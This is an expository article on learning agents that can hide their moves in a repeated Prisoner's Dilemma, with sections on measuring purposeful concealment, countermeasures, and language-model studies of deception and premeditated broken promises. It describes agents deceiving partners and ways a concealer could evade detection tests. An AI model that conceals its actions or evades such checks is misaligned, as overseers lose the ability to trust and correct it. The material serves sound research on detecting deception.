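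- **Starting estimates.** *Self-Play q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* shows that, even without exploration, Q-learners can move from always defecting to cooperating if their starting estimates are optimistic enough. In the hidden-move game, high starting estimates would also speed up hiding. If every estimate starts at 60, more than any action can be worth, each one falls when the learner tries that action, so the learner soon tries all the others.
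- **Distance from grim's threshold.** In *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022), the share of cooperative strategies among Q-learners depends on how far the game lies from the point where grim just deters defection.

The last result suggests why the response to blanks matters so much. At δ = 0.9, cooperating with a grim partner earns 16 points more than defecting openly. But if that partner ignores blanks and hiding doesn't reduce the payoff, cooperating earns 20 points less than hidden defection. The payoffs and discount factor are the same in both cases, so a pair could cross the threshold as its response to blanks changes.

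### Why both might go on hiding

Once neither player cooperates, neither benefits from hiding its moves, so a hiding cost should eventually eliminate hidden moves. Several features of learning can delay this for a long time.

One is that A formed its estimate for hiding while B still cooperated. Suppose the estimate is 49 when B starts hiding defections too. If A keeps hiding its own, the estimate falls towards 9 by 1% of the remaining distance each round. It takes about 207 rounds to reach 14, A's old estimate for open defection. Until then, A keeps giving up points to hide because its estimate still reflects payoffs it can no longer get.

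The delay is longer if A has hardly ever defected openly after a round in which both players hid. Suppose its estimate for hiding has settled at 9, while its estimates for defecting openly and for the unfamiliar record that follows are both zero. Open defection is actually worth slightly more than hiding, but A has to try it 62 times before its estimates reflect this. If A tries open defection once every forty rounds while exploring, that takes about 2,500 rounds.

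Even with a hiding cost of 0.1 points, random endings can obscure the difference in value between hidden and open moves. At a learning rate of 0.1, a hidden defection in the last round of a game lowers that move's estimated value from 9 to about 8.2, a drop eight times the hiding cost. The cost therefore breaks the tie on average but can't reliably eliminate hidden moves. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 cuts the drop to 0.08 points. Raising the cost to 1 point would also make the difference large enough to learn, but it would discourage hiding from the start.

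If hiding is free, open and hidden defection are both worth 10, so each learner keeps playing whichever happens to have the higher estimate when exploration ends. If each player were equally likely to end up with either, independently of the other, both would hide in a quarter of runs and exactly one would hide in half. Hiding could be more common than this, because hidden defection often has the higher estimate when cooperation collapses.

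Hiding can still be worthwhile if some cooperation survives. If A cooperates openly in 20% of rounds and would stop after seeing a defection, B gains by hiding its defections as long as doing so lowers its payoff by less than 0.72 points a round. If A is in the same position, both may give up points to hide for as long as some cooperation remains. But each would earn more by cooperating less, so independent learners should gradually stop cooperating.

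In larger populations, raising the cost of deception doesn't always reduce it. *Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) models a population of cooperators, open defectors and defectors that give up some payoff to pass as cooperators. The deceivers can do better when deception has a higher cost, because the types displace one another in a cycle. A and B are a pair of learners with no such population, so this result gives little reason to expect that a higher cost would make them hide more.

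## Testing whether hiding serves a purpose

A learner that hides half of its moves may gain nothing by it. It may be choosing hidden moves at random as it explores, it may score the same either way because hiding carries no penalty, or it may still be hiding after the benefit has gone. A Q-learner has no intentions, so "purpose" here means only that the agent hides because hiding prevents retaliation, and would stop if hiding no longer did so. To establish this, an experimenter has to show that the agent mainly hides defections, then change whether hiding prevents retaliation and see whether the agent changes how often it hides.

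### Measuring which moves an agent hides

The table gives invented counts for two agents over 1,000 rounds each. Both defect in 40% of rounds and hide 35% of their moves.

| | Open C | Hidden C | Open D | Hidden D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selective agent | 570 | 30 | 80 | 320 |
| Indiscriminate agent | 390 | 210 | 260 | 140 |

The simplest measure is how often an agent hides its defections minus how often it hides its cooperative moves. The selective agent hides 80% of its defections and 5% of its cooperative moves, a difference of 75 percentage points. The indiscriminate agent hides 35% of each, so the difference is zero.

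Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the move from whether it was open or hidden. If m is the move, v its visibility and p the share of rounds, it equals

I = Σ p(m, v) × log₂ [p(m, v) / (p(m) p(v))],

summed over the four combinations. For the selective agent this is 0.47 bits, out of a possible 0.97 for an agent that defects 40% of the time. For the indiscriminate agent it is zero.

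It makes sense to report both the mutual information between move and hiding and the difference between the rates at which the agent hides defection and cooperation. Mutual information doesn't show which move the agent hides, so an agent that hid only its cooperation would also score high. It is also small for rare events. An agent that defects in 1% of rounds and hides exactly those moves has a difference of 100 percentage points but only 0.08 bits of mutual information.

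Exploration can distort both measures. Suppose an agent always chooses open cooperation but explores in 10% of rounds. Half of its exploratory defections are hidden, compared with under 3% of its cooperative moves, so it scores 47 percentage points without ever choosing to hide. The experimenter should therefore leave out exploratory moves, which the program logs. The remaining moves may reflect very few decisions. A Q-learner with exploration switched off always responds to the same record in the same way, so a difference of 100 percentage points over 1,000 rounds could come from two entries in its table.

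Neither measure works for the most successful concealer, which defects and hides the move in every round. Because it never cooperates, the difference is undefined and the mutual information is zero. The saved Q-tables are more useful. In the earlier example of a learner facing a grim partner that ignores blanks, hiding raises the final value of defection by 35 points and lowers that of cooperation by 0.1.

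### Changing what hiding achieves

An agent could hide mostly defections for reasons unrelated to retaliation, so the next step is to change the partner. The table shows the discounted totals for three scripted partners when δ = 0.9 and hiding subtracts 1 point.

| Partner | Open cooperation | Open defection | Hidden defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grim, ignores blanks | 30 | 14 | **40** |
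| Always cooperates | 30 | **50** | 40 |
| Grim, treats a blank as defection | **30** | 14 | 13 |

A different action is best against each partner. An agent that hides to escape retaliation should hide its defections from the first partner, defect openly on the second, which always cooperates, and cooperate openly with the third, which punishes blanks. If it keeps hiding from the second, avoiding retaliation can't explain the hiding. If it keeps hiding from the third, it either hasn't learned that blanks are now punished or isn't responding to payoffs at all.

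The agent has to train with each partner, because a fixed policy can't adapt to a new one. Training can continue from the saved tables to test whether retaliation sustains existing hiding, or start from scratch to test whether hiding arises without retaliation. Both versions need thousands of rounds and a learning rate again lowered to about 0.01.

Raising the hiding cost, c, in steps helps show why an agent hides. If hiding disappears when c goes from 0 to 0.1, hiding and not hiding probably had equal payoffs at c = 0. Against a grim partner that ignores blanks, an agent that has learned all the payoffs should hide until c reaches 2 and then cooperate. An agent that stops hiding only near 3.6 is behaving as if its only alternative were open defection, so it may never have learned the value of cooperating. If hiding continues well beyond 3.6, the first thing to check is whether the program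 is deducting the cost.

When both agents learn, the partner's response to blanks keeps changing, so the experimenter should also freeze one agent's strategy while the other keeps learning. Suppose B is frozen. If A keeps hiding, hiding probably raises A's score against B's current strategy. If A stops hiding, its earlier hiding depended on a strategy B no longer uses. Freezing A instead shows whether B would eventually learn to retaliate against blanks.

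Freezing B also makes it possible to check individual moves directly. The program replays a game up to a hidden defection, shows B the defection instead of the blank, and compares B's next move with the one it makes after seeing the blank. If B cooperates even after seeing the defection, hiding that move did not prevent retaliation.

All of these tests need many random seeds, and their results should be counted by run rather than by round. Suppose two learners always defect, hiding is free, and each learner is equally likely to settle on open or hidden moves. The chance that one of them, picked in advance, hides in 15 or more of 20 runs is about 2%. Even that result could come from the bias towards hidden defection described earlier, without hiding serving any purpose. Much stronger evidence of a purpose would be a learner that hides in 18 of 20 runs against the partner that ignores blanks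 and in 2 of 20 against the partner that always cooperates.

### Whether deception appears without a reward for it

Agents may also fail to learn deception that would help them. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes training six agents to play soldiers on a shared map. Four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to kill the general, and one neutral green soldier earns points by cutting wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on.

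Some red agents received only the game's rewards. Others also received a "deception bonus" for actions that would mislead the other players about their team. The bonus was −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which an observer should multiply the probability it gives to the agent's true role. An action that halves this probability is rewarded, and one that reveals the role is penalized.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. With it, blue assigned an average probability of 0.617 to players' true roles, compared with 0.707 against the other red agents. A blue player that ignored everyone's behavior and used the number of players on each team would have assigned them 0.659. Red's average game score also improved, from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss is −10.

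Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception was either less valuable to red than expected or too hard to learn. The better score supports the second explanation, but the gain was small, appeared only at the end of training and came from four runs per group. The green agent learned to mislead others without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, and that green therefore had to look like something else so that blue would not attack it.

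A run without hidden moves doesn't prove that hiding would not have benefited the agents. Rewarding agents for hiding would not solve this problem, because they would then hide whether or not it prevented retaliation. *AI Deception* (2025) similarly distinguishes deception that designers build into the training objective from deception that emerges as a by-product of learning. But a designer can calculate a bonus purely as a measurement, without adding it to the agents' reward, as Aitchison and colleagues did for the blue and green teams.

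More recent experiments with language models have found frequent deception without a special reward. These models have learned from large amounts of human text, so they don't have to discover deception by trial and error. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) had four models choose among four rooms, three with food and one with a one-point penalty. A model scored 2 points if it was alone in a food room and 1 point if it shared the room with one other. Only one model knew which room was bad, and nobody told it to deceive. It did so in 73% of 392 runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. These figures include runs in which the informed model only kept quiet.

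When Casey and colleagues told all four players that one of them knew the bad room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. This resembles a partner learning to be suspicious of blanks. But the informed model read the same notice and may have taken it as a hint to share what it knew. The game also had only one round, so that model had no later retaliation to avoid.

Frequent deception doesn't necessarily help the deceiver. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which some players are secretly impostors. The models mostly gave ambiguous answers instead of lying outright, and this rarely improved their chances of winning. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), models bidding against each other deceived by default. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they fabricated more but didn't win more often.

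### Misleading a learner with visible moves

An agent can also profit from deceiving a learner without hiding anything. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, studied opponents that choose their moves based on how often the other player has made each move. They too use the term "deception bonus", but for a difference in payoffs rather than a training reward. It is the most a player can earn by choosing its sequence of moves to mislead the opponent, minus the most it could earn by announcing a strategy in advance. The announced strategy may be random, such as playing left with probability one half.

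One of their examples works like a guessing game. A player chooses left or right. The learner can guess the choice, winning a point from the player if it is right and losing one if it is wrong, or it can pass for a tiny guaranteed gain. It always picks the option that would have scored best against all of the player's past moves, and guesses left if all three options are tied.

If the player announces that it will choose at random, the learner passes and the player earns nothing. Announcing any other mix loses points, because the learner guesses the more likely side. But the player can do better by alternating, starting with right.

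| Round | Past moves (left, right) | Learner | Player | Player's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, 0 | guesses left | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | guesses right | left | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | passes | right | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | guesses right | left | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | passes | right | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | guesses right | left | 1 |

The last two rows repeat for the rest of the game, so the player earns 6 points in ten rounds and the deception bonus is 6. The learner sees every move but treats past moves as a random sample of what comes next.

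This trick doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ahmadi and colleagues show that no bonus is possible if one action is always best for such a learner. Defection always earns more in a single round, so the learner would defect whatever it had seen. Against a partner that plays grim, however, a player can gain by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in a known final round, even when its moves are visible. If an agent that hides its moves earns a surprisingly high payoff, the experimenter should therefore compare it with the always-visible control before attributing the payoff to hiding.

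Ahmadi and colleagues found that, in randomly generated games, the average bonus was much larger when one player's gain was the other's loss. It was consistently low when the players' payoffs were independent.

### Language models that break their announcements

Language models can write a plan before they act, which seems to offer a more direct view of purpose. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then chose its actual move. The table shows how often models broke their announcements when all five players were copies of the same model.

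| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated, meaning that the model had already planned in private to announce one move and make another. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaks were premeditated.

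Models that often broke their announcements were not always exploiting the other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so ordering the expensive meal shifts part of its cost onto the others. GPT-5.2 promised to order the cheap meal, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.00 per round. Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements, but it did so by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one, and it earned 2.99 per round.

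An earlier experiment by the same group found much less sign of planning. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned announcements to models and had them play a single round. Nine models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, but most usually gave no sign in their written reasoning of knowing that they were doing so. The researchers also counted each type of broken promise only in situations where it was possible. A hiding experiment could similarly count only rounds in which the partner is still cooperating and would retaliate against an open defection, because hiding in any other round can't prevent retaliation.

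The planning stage may have encouraged the models to plan deception. Its prompt asked each model what it intended to do and, separately, what it would say in public. Shi (2026) acknowledges in *The Structure of Deception*, a thesis covering these experiments, that models given a planning stage use it to plan, including planning deception.

*What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, tests whether hiding serves a purpose. Four copies of GPT-5.4 gathered resources to keep a settlement alive. Each had a private goal and could send messages or stay silent. They had no payoff table and no required announcements, and the prompts never mentioned deception or strategy.

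| | Shared goals | Competing goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages classified as deceptive | 28.65% | 21.65% |
| Rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 24.65% |
| Rounds with impulsive deception | 20.10% | 6.15% |

Premeditation continued after the announcements were removed, but it took a different form. Depending on the goals, 61–93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the models planned to withhold information and then said nothing. The models with shared goals had little reason to mislead each other, but more of their messages counted as deceptive. Many of these messages may have been guesses presented as facts, since fabrication increased as the settlement's supplies ran down.

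The comparison can't show how much of the original premeditation came from the protocol, because the later test used a different model and a different task, and it kept the private plan. A cleaner test would run the same model in the same game, varying whether there is a planning stage and whether announcements are required or optional.

The shift towards silence is the closest these experiments come to hidden moves, but an agent may be silent for reasons other than hiding something. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, counts silence as concealment only if the model knew the fact, the fact mattered and leaving it out would create a false impression. In the hidden-move game, researchers can test whether a move mattered to the partner by replaying the round with the move revealed.

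An experimenter can easily overlook whether the model understood that its partner would see a blank. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark that evaluates deception only after the model has shown that it knows the relevant fact. An experimenter could ask a model what its partner sees after a hidden move and how the partner responds to an open defection. Asking after the game would be best, since the questions might suggest hiding to the model.

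The experiments on broken announcements show that models often break them without being instructed to deceive, but the experiments don't estimate how often models would hide moves. In *When Agents Lie*, every player saw all the announcements, moves and payoffs after each round, so breaking an announcement could not protect a player from later retaliation. The models also adapted only through what they read during the game, whereas A and B learn by changing their policies between games.

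*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists comparing behavior under different incentives as one way to measure strategic deception. This approach would also work for language models. The experimenter could give a model the same four actions and tell it which of the three scripted partners it faces. If the model hides to escape retaliation, its choice should change with the partner, without further training and even if nobody asks it for a plan.

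## Keeping cooperation going when moves can be hidden

A designer who wants cooperation to last can increase the penalty for hiding, make the partner respond to hidden moves, or give the partner other evidence about what happened. No known experiment has tested two learners that can both hide past moves, so the evidence comes from people, evolutionary models and learners in related games.

| Response | How it works | Main drawback |
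| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge for hiding | Removes some or all of the temptation gain | Someone must be able to impose the charge |
| Punish on suspicion | The partner defects for a few rounds after a blank | Cooperators suffer when their moves go missing by accident |
| Judge by results | The partner cooperates while its own average payoff is high enough | It is slow and requires payoffs during the game |
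| Test how the other agent learns | The partner checks whether the visible moves fit a cooperative learner | It requires many observations |
| Make decisions visible | Each agent can predict the other's move | It helps only some learners, and only in some games |

### Charging for hiding

A charge of 2 points for each hidden move, equal to the temptation gain, always removes the advantage of hidden defection over cooperation. A smaller charge is enough if the partner occasionally retaliates after a blank. For example, against a grim partner that retaliates after 5% of blanks, any charge above 1.1 points makes cooperation the better choice at δ = 0.9.

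People have responded to a much smaller charge for hiding their moves. In *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, Kamei had 236 participants play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of four, with random pairing in every period and a 95% chance of another period. Mutual cooperation earned each player 25 points, and mutual defection earned each 10. A player who defected on a cooperator earned 30, and the cooperator earned 5. In some sessions, players could hide their identification numbers from their partners, either free or for 2 points each time. Moves made under a hidden number did not enter the record that later partners saw.

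The table shows how often participants cooperated. When nobody saw any identification numbers, the figure was 33.4%.

| What the record shows | Numbers always visible | Hiding is free | Hiding costs 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The partner's past moves towards this player | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| The partner's past moves towards anyone in the group | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

With the first type of record, participants hid 39.5% of the time when hiding was free and 3.3% when it cost 2 points. With the second type, the rates were 30.0% and 2.9%. The charge raised average earnings because almost nobody paid it. With the first type of record, earnings rose from 14.5 to 20.0 points a period.

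The charge for hiding was only 40% of the temptation gain, so a player who hid and defected on a cooperator still earned 28 points instead of 25. Kamei suggests that people are especially drawn to an option when it is free, as experiments on free products have found. A Q-learner has no such reaction, and a charge of the same proportion in the hidden-move game would be 0.8 points. Against a grim partner that ignores blanks, hidden defection would still earn 42 points a game, compared with 30 for cooperation.

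Hiding an identity also differs from hiding a move. Kamei's participants always learned what their current partner had done, but not always who the partner was. They also knew before moving that the partner was hiding, so they could defect immediately. When hiding was free and the record covered only moves towards the same player, participants who showed their numbers cooperated in the first period with 64.5% of partners who did the same and 36.0% of those who hid. A partner's cooperation was worth 20 points, so hiders lost about 5.7 points on average, slightly more than the 5 points gained by defecting. In the hidden-move game, the blank appears only after the round, when a defector has already received the temptation gain.

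*To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment* (Rockenbach and Milinski, 2011) reports that some people paid to hide low contributions to their group, and displayed high ones, when they knew that observers might choose them as social partners. The observers chose high contributors. In the Max Planck Society's *Punishment of egoistic behaviour is not rewarded*, Milinski describes the contest between participants and observers as a kind of arms race. Participants also paid to hide severe punishment of others, although punishment seemed to make no difference to the observers' choices. Hiding retaliation would be counterproductive between two learning agents, because the partner could not learn what its defection had led to.

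Evolutionary models show how a charge for hiding moves might affect a population. In *Costly hide and seek pays*, conditional cooperators recognize an open defector with probability p but never recognize a disguised one. If players meet at random, disguised defectors beat cooperators whenever the disguise costs less than the temptation gain. This matches the two-player result when the partner ignores blanks. If players interact only with their neighbors on a grid, disguised defectors can survive a somewhat higher cost. With a temptation gain of 0.3, they disappear only when the cost exceeds about 0.4. Cooperators then take over, provided that p is at least 0.27.

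The model also suggests that improving the detection of open defection alone can be a mistake. At a disguise cost of 0.2, better detection eventually reduces the number of open defectors but barely changes the number of cooperators, because disguised defectors replace the open ones. With a temptation gain of 0.7, a moderate detection rate can produce full cooperation, but a higher rate destroys it. A partner that always punishes open defection but ignores blanks could similarly push a learner towards hiding.

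In *Strategy dependent learning activity in cyclic dominant systems*, Szolnoki and Chen (2020) tried to protect one type of player at a time by making it slower to copy its neighbors. Protecting cooperators mainly increased the number of disguised defectors, which exploit them. Protecting disguised defectors mainly helped open defectors, which outcompete them because a disguise lowers a player's payoff. These effects depend on all three types coexisting, so they don't directly apply to a single pair of learners.

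### Punishing on suspicion

Permanent defection after any blank deters hiding, but it also ends cooperation whenever a fault turns a cooperative move into a blank.

Green and Porter (1984) analyzed a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Cartel members see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price could mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. In the model, a price below a set level starts a price war of fixed length, after which the members go back to cooperating. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand causes every price war. The wars are still necessary, because cheating would be profitable if a low price had no consequences.

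The same approach works in the hidden-move game. Suppose that hiding is free and that a fraction e of A's open moves reach B as blanks by accident. After any blank, both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. They both know when a blank has occurred, so they start and stop together. The punishment gives each player a discounted total of

L = P(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ).

If W is the value of honest cooperation, then

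W = R + δ[(1 − e)W + e(L + δ^k W)].

If A hides one defection and then returns to honest cooperation, it gets

T + δ(L + δ^k W).

The table compares the two at δ = 0.9 when one open move in ten goes missing.

| Length of punishment | Honest cooperation | Hiding one defection | Does it deter hiding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 round | 28.3 | 28.9 | No |
| 2 rounds | 27.1 | 26.5 | Yes |
| 5 rounds | 24.6 | 21.8 | Yes |
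| Permanent | 20.5 | 14.0 | Yes |

A two-round punishment is enough to deter hidden defection, and a longer one only makes honest players lose more points. Cooperation would be worth 30 points without accidental blanks. Compared with that, each honest player loses about 2.9 points a game if punishment lasts two rounds and 9.5 if it is permanent. A one-round punishment does not deter hidden defection, and honest players still lose 1.7 points.

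*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports a similar problem in an experiment where people contributed to a shared fund and could pay to punish one another. When participants observed contributions accurately, more severe punishment raised both contributions and average payoffs, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. When observation was imperfect, the relationship between severity and payoffs was U-shaped, and a standard punishment option lowered payoffs even in the long run. Participants punished by deducting points, so the experiment doesn't show how severe retaliation by defection should be.

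Learners would need a counter in the record to follow the two-round rule, because a policy based only on the previous round can't distinguish the first round of punishment from the second. The designer would also have to estimate how often honest players' moves are hidden by accident, including by exploration. If accidents are more common than expected, honest players lose more to punishment, and the shortest punishment that still deters hiding may also change.

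### Judging a partner by results

Instead of reacting to each blank, B can watch its own payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed agents that cooperate while their average payoff is above a threshold and defect otherwise. The threshold is

(1 − α) × payoff from mutual cooperation + α × payoff from cooperating with a defector,

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how lenient the agent is. With the payoffs used here and α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

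Suppose both players cooperate for nine rounds and A hides a defection in the tenth. B's average falls to exactly 2.7, which is no longer above the threshold, so B defects in round 11. If A cooperates in that round, B receives 5 points, its average rises to about 2.9, and B starts cooperating again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". If A defects in round 11 instead, B's average falls to about 2.5 and B keeps defecting.

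The same hidden defection in round 30 would lower B's average only to 2.9, so B would not react. The rule therefore becomes less sensitive to a single defection as the game goes on. A can also defect in slightly less than 10% of rounds without triggering a lasting response. A then earns up to 3.2 points a round and B about 2.7. A smaller α would reduce this exploitation but make B more likely to punish a cooperator by mistake.

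Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the rule works in the long run for a broad class of games, though their results don't guarantee anything about short games. If the partner cooperates, both players' average payoffs approach the payoff from mutual cooperation. If the partner's behavior keeps the agent's average payoff below the threshold, the partner can't earn more than the payoff from mutual defection.

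In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, B doesn't need this rule, because B can tell A's move from each payoff. The rule is more useful when payoffs are noisy, as in the version described earlier, where cooperating with a cooperator earns 4 points 80% of the time and −1 otherwise. After ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, B's average would be at or below the threshold of 2.7 in 32% of games. Setting α to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 1.5 and the chance of a false alarm after ten rounds to 3%, but A could then defect in almost half of all rounds.

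To allow for random variation, Peysakhovich and Lerer simulated many games between cooperators and based the threshold on the low end of the resulting payoffs. They tested the method in a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving the young fish for the partner. The threshold agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly limited their losses against agents that caught everything.

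The rule failed when harm was rare and severe. In a version of the video game Pong, an agent gained 1 point by scoring, and its partner lost 2. A partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating with a threshold agent than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the 2-point loss with a 10% chance of losing 20 points, which is the same average loss. In games of 1,000 time steps, the partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting, because the threshold agent often detected the harm too late.

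A second type of agent estimated the consequences of each move as soon as its partner made it. In the risky version, its partners still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating. But this agent has to see its partner's moves, so it can't replace the threshold rule when they are hidden.

Peysakhovich and Lerer train one policy on the two players' combined reward and another on the agent's own reward, and the threshold determines which one the agent uses. The threshold agents therefore don't discover cooperation by pursuing their own reward, and someone who gives B this rule has already decided what cooperation means. An experiment could use such a B to test whether A stops hiding its moves, but not whether two independent learners would find the rule themselves.

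### Testing how the partner learns

Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, extended tit-for-tat to agents that keep learning while they play. Their agent, called learning tit-for-tat, cooperates if its partner seems to be learning to cooperate and punishes the partner otherwise. It trains one policy to maximize the two players' total reward and another to minimize the partner's reward.

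At the end of each 20-round game, the agent compares two explanations for the partner's recent moves. The first is that the partner is also learning to maximize the total reward, with some exploration. The second is a flexible model fitted to those moves. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent uses its punishment policy for one game. It announces the punishment so that the partner doesn't mistake it for a defection and punish the agent in return.

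In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents learned to cooperate. They also came to cooperate with an opponent designed to exploit the test. This opponent ran the same test on its own behavior and defected only when it expected to pass. A learning tit-for-tat agent kept punishing an ordinary selfish learner, which left both with low payoffs.

The test works better over long periods. Clifton and Riché also considered a contest in which two designers chose agents and the test's sensitivity. They measured payoffs over 4,000 rounds, and only the second designer could choose the exploiting opponent. In equilibrium, the first designer's agent averaged −1.23 points a round and the second's −1.08. Mutual cooperation would have given each −1 and mutual defection −2, so exploitation was possible but limited. With more training, every combination of agents they tested converged to mutual cooperation.

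The method assumes that the agents see all of each other's moves and rewards. If A hid every defection, all its visible moves would be cooperative and it would easily pass the test. An obvious change is to include blanks in the test as actions to be explained. With the settings suggested earlier, a learner that chooses open cooperation still hides in about 5% of rounds through exploration. Over 100 rounds, it would produce 12 or more blanks less than 1% of the time, so a count that high would be good evidence that A is hiding on purpose.

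This test couldn't catch a learner that hid no more often than exploration would make it hide. But if A defected in only 5% of rounds, it would gain at most 0.1 points a round over steady cooperation. The larger problem is that the test takes 100 rounds, or about ten games at an average of ten rounds each, so B has to keep a count from one game to the next.

### Making decisions visible

The most direct response is to let each agent see how the other makes decisions. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested this with pairs of learners in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. Before moving, each agent could predict how the other would act towards it. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, each had to act without predicting the other at least one time in a thousand. The agents updated their policies after every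 round and played again.

Here a player can respond to a defection before it happens, so hiding the move afterwards would not protect the defector. Despite this transparency, ordinary gradient learners still learned to defect. Learners that anticipated each other's learning, using LOLA or a related method called SOS, mostly cooperated. At a typical setting, two LOLA learners averaged about 29 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation.

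Hutter also started ordinary learners close to a policy that cooperates only if it predicts cooperation. They cooperated at first, but cooperation began to break down after a few hundred updates. When the partner is almost certain to cooperate conditionally, an agent does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids occasional punishment. As the agent's cooperation becomes less conditional, the partner has less reason to cooperate. Retaliation against blanks could weaken similarly. If the only blanks B sees come from A's exploration, B may learn to ignore them, which would make hidden defection profitable again.

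The results were much worse in the game of chicken, where two defectors each got −30 instead of 10. A player facing a defector does better by cooperating, so each wants to defect and make the other give way. Ordinary learners ended with one always defecting and the other always cooperating, for an average of 20 points across the two roles. Two LOLA learners that each anticipated a learning step three times the actual size averaged about 21, although mutual cooperation would have given them 30 each. When only one did this and the other anticipated a step of the actual size, the first earned about 33 points and the second about 10.

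Some pairs using a simplified version of either learning method and a large anticipated step reached the worst outcome, where both agents kept defecting because each expected the other to give way. Hidden moves could create a similar conflict between opponent-aware learners. As calculated earlier, A can hide many defections while B still does best to cooperate. Each player would prefer to be A, and if both insist on it, they will both defect.

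Making an agent's policy readable also discloses more than showing its move does, because the policy reveals how often the agent would hide a defection. If different people deploy the two agents, both have to agree to this disclosure and make sure that the visible policy is the one the agent actually uses.

### When hiding protects cooperation

Hidden moves can also help both players if one defects by accident. Suppose two tit-for-tat players, A and B, are cooperating when A defects by mistake in round 2. The table shows what happens if B sees the defection and what happens if B sees a blank and treats it as cooperation.

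| Round | Visible mistake: moves of A, B | Payoffs | Hidden mistake: moves of A, B | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 5 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |

If the mistake is visible, each player keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. At δ = 0.9, the discounted payoffs from round 2 onwards are 26.3 for A and 23.7 for B. If the mistake stays hidden, they are 32 and 27, so even B, the victim of the mistake, does better when it doesn't see it.

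In the game described earlier, A can't deliberately hide a mistake, because it chooses whether to hide at the same time as it chooses its move. To allow this, the designer would have to let A decide whether to hide after learning which move it actually made. But A could then also hide intentional defections, and B would see the same blank in both cases.

B therefore can't forgive every blank. If it retaliates at the break-even rate of 74% calculated earlier for tit-for-tat, it can forgive about a quarter of them. But B could forgive open defections at the same rate, with the same effect on deterrence. If both players did this, a visible mistake would lead to about three rounds of retaliation on average, rather than endless retaliation. Hiding mistakes is therefore most useful when the partner retaliates too rigidly against the defections it sees.

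Showing players what their partners intended can also prevent the feud. In *It's the Thought That Counts* (2015), Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber had people play repeated games in which chance sometimes changed their moves. Participants cooperated more when they could see their partners' intended moves than when they couldn't, and about as much as in games without errors. Players who know the intended move can forgive an accidental defection and still punish a deliberate one, which they can't do when the move is simply hidden.

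But people don't always judge by intentions. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment by Cushman and colleagues (2009) in which one player divided money by choosing between two dice. One die usually produced an equal split and the other rarely did. Participants' responses depended heavily on how the die landed, even though the choice of die was better evidence of the player's intentions.

With learners, the program can identify which moves came from exploration, so it could record each of these moves as a special symbol. This would increase the number of possible one-round records from nine to sixteen. B could then safely ignore a marked accident and still treat an ordinary blank with suspicion. The program itself must add the symbol, because otherwise A could learn to label its deliberate defections as accidents.
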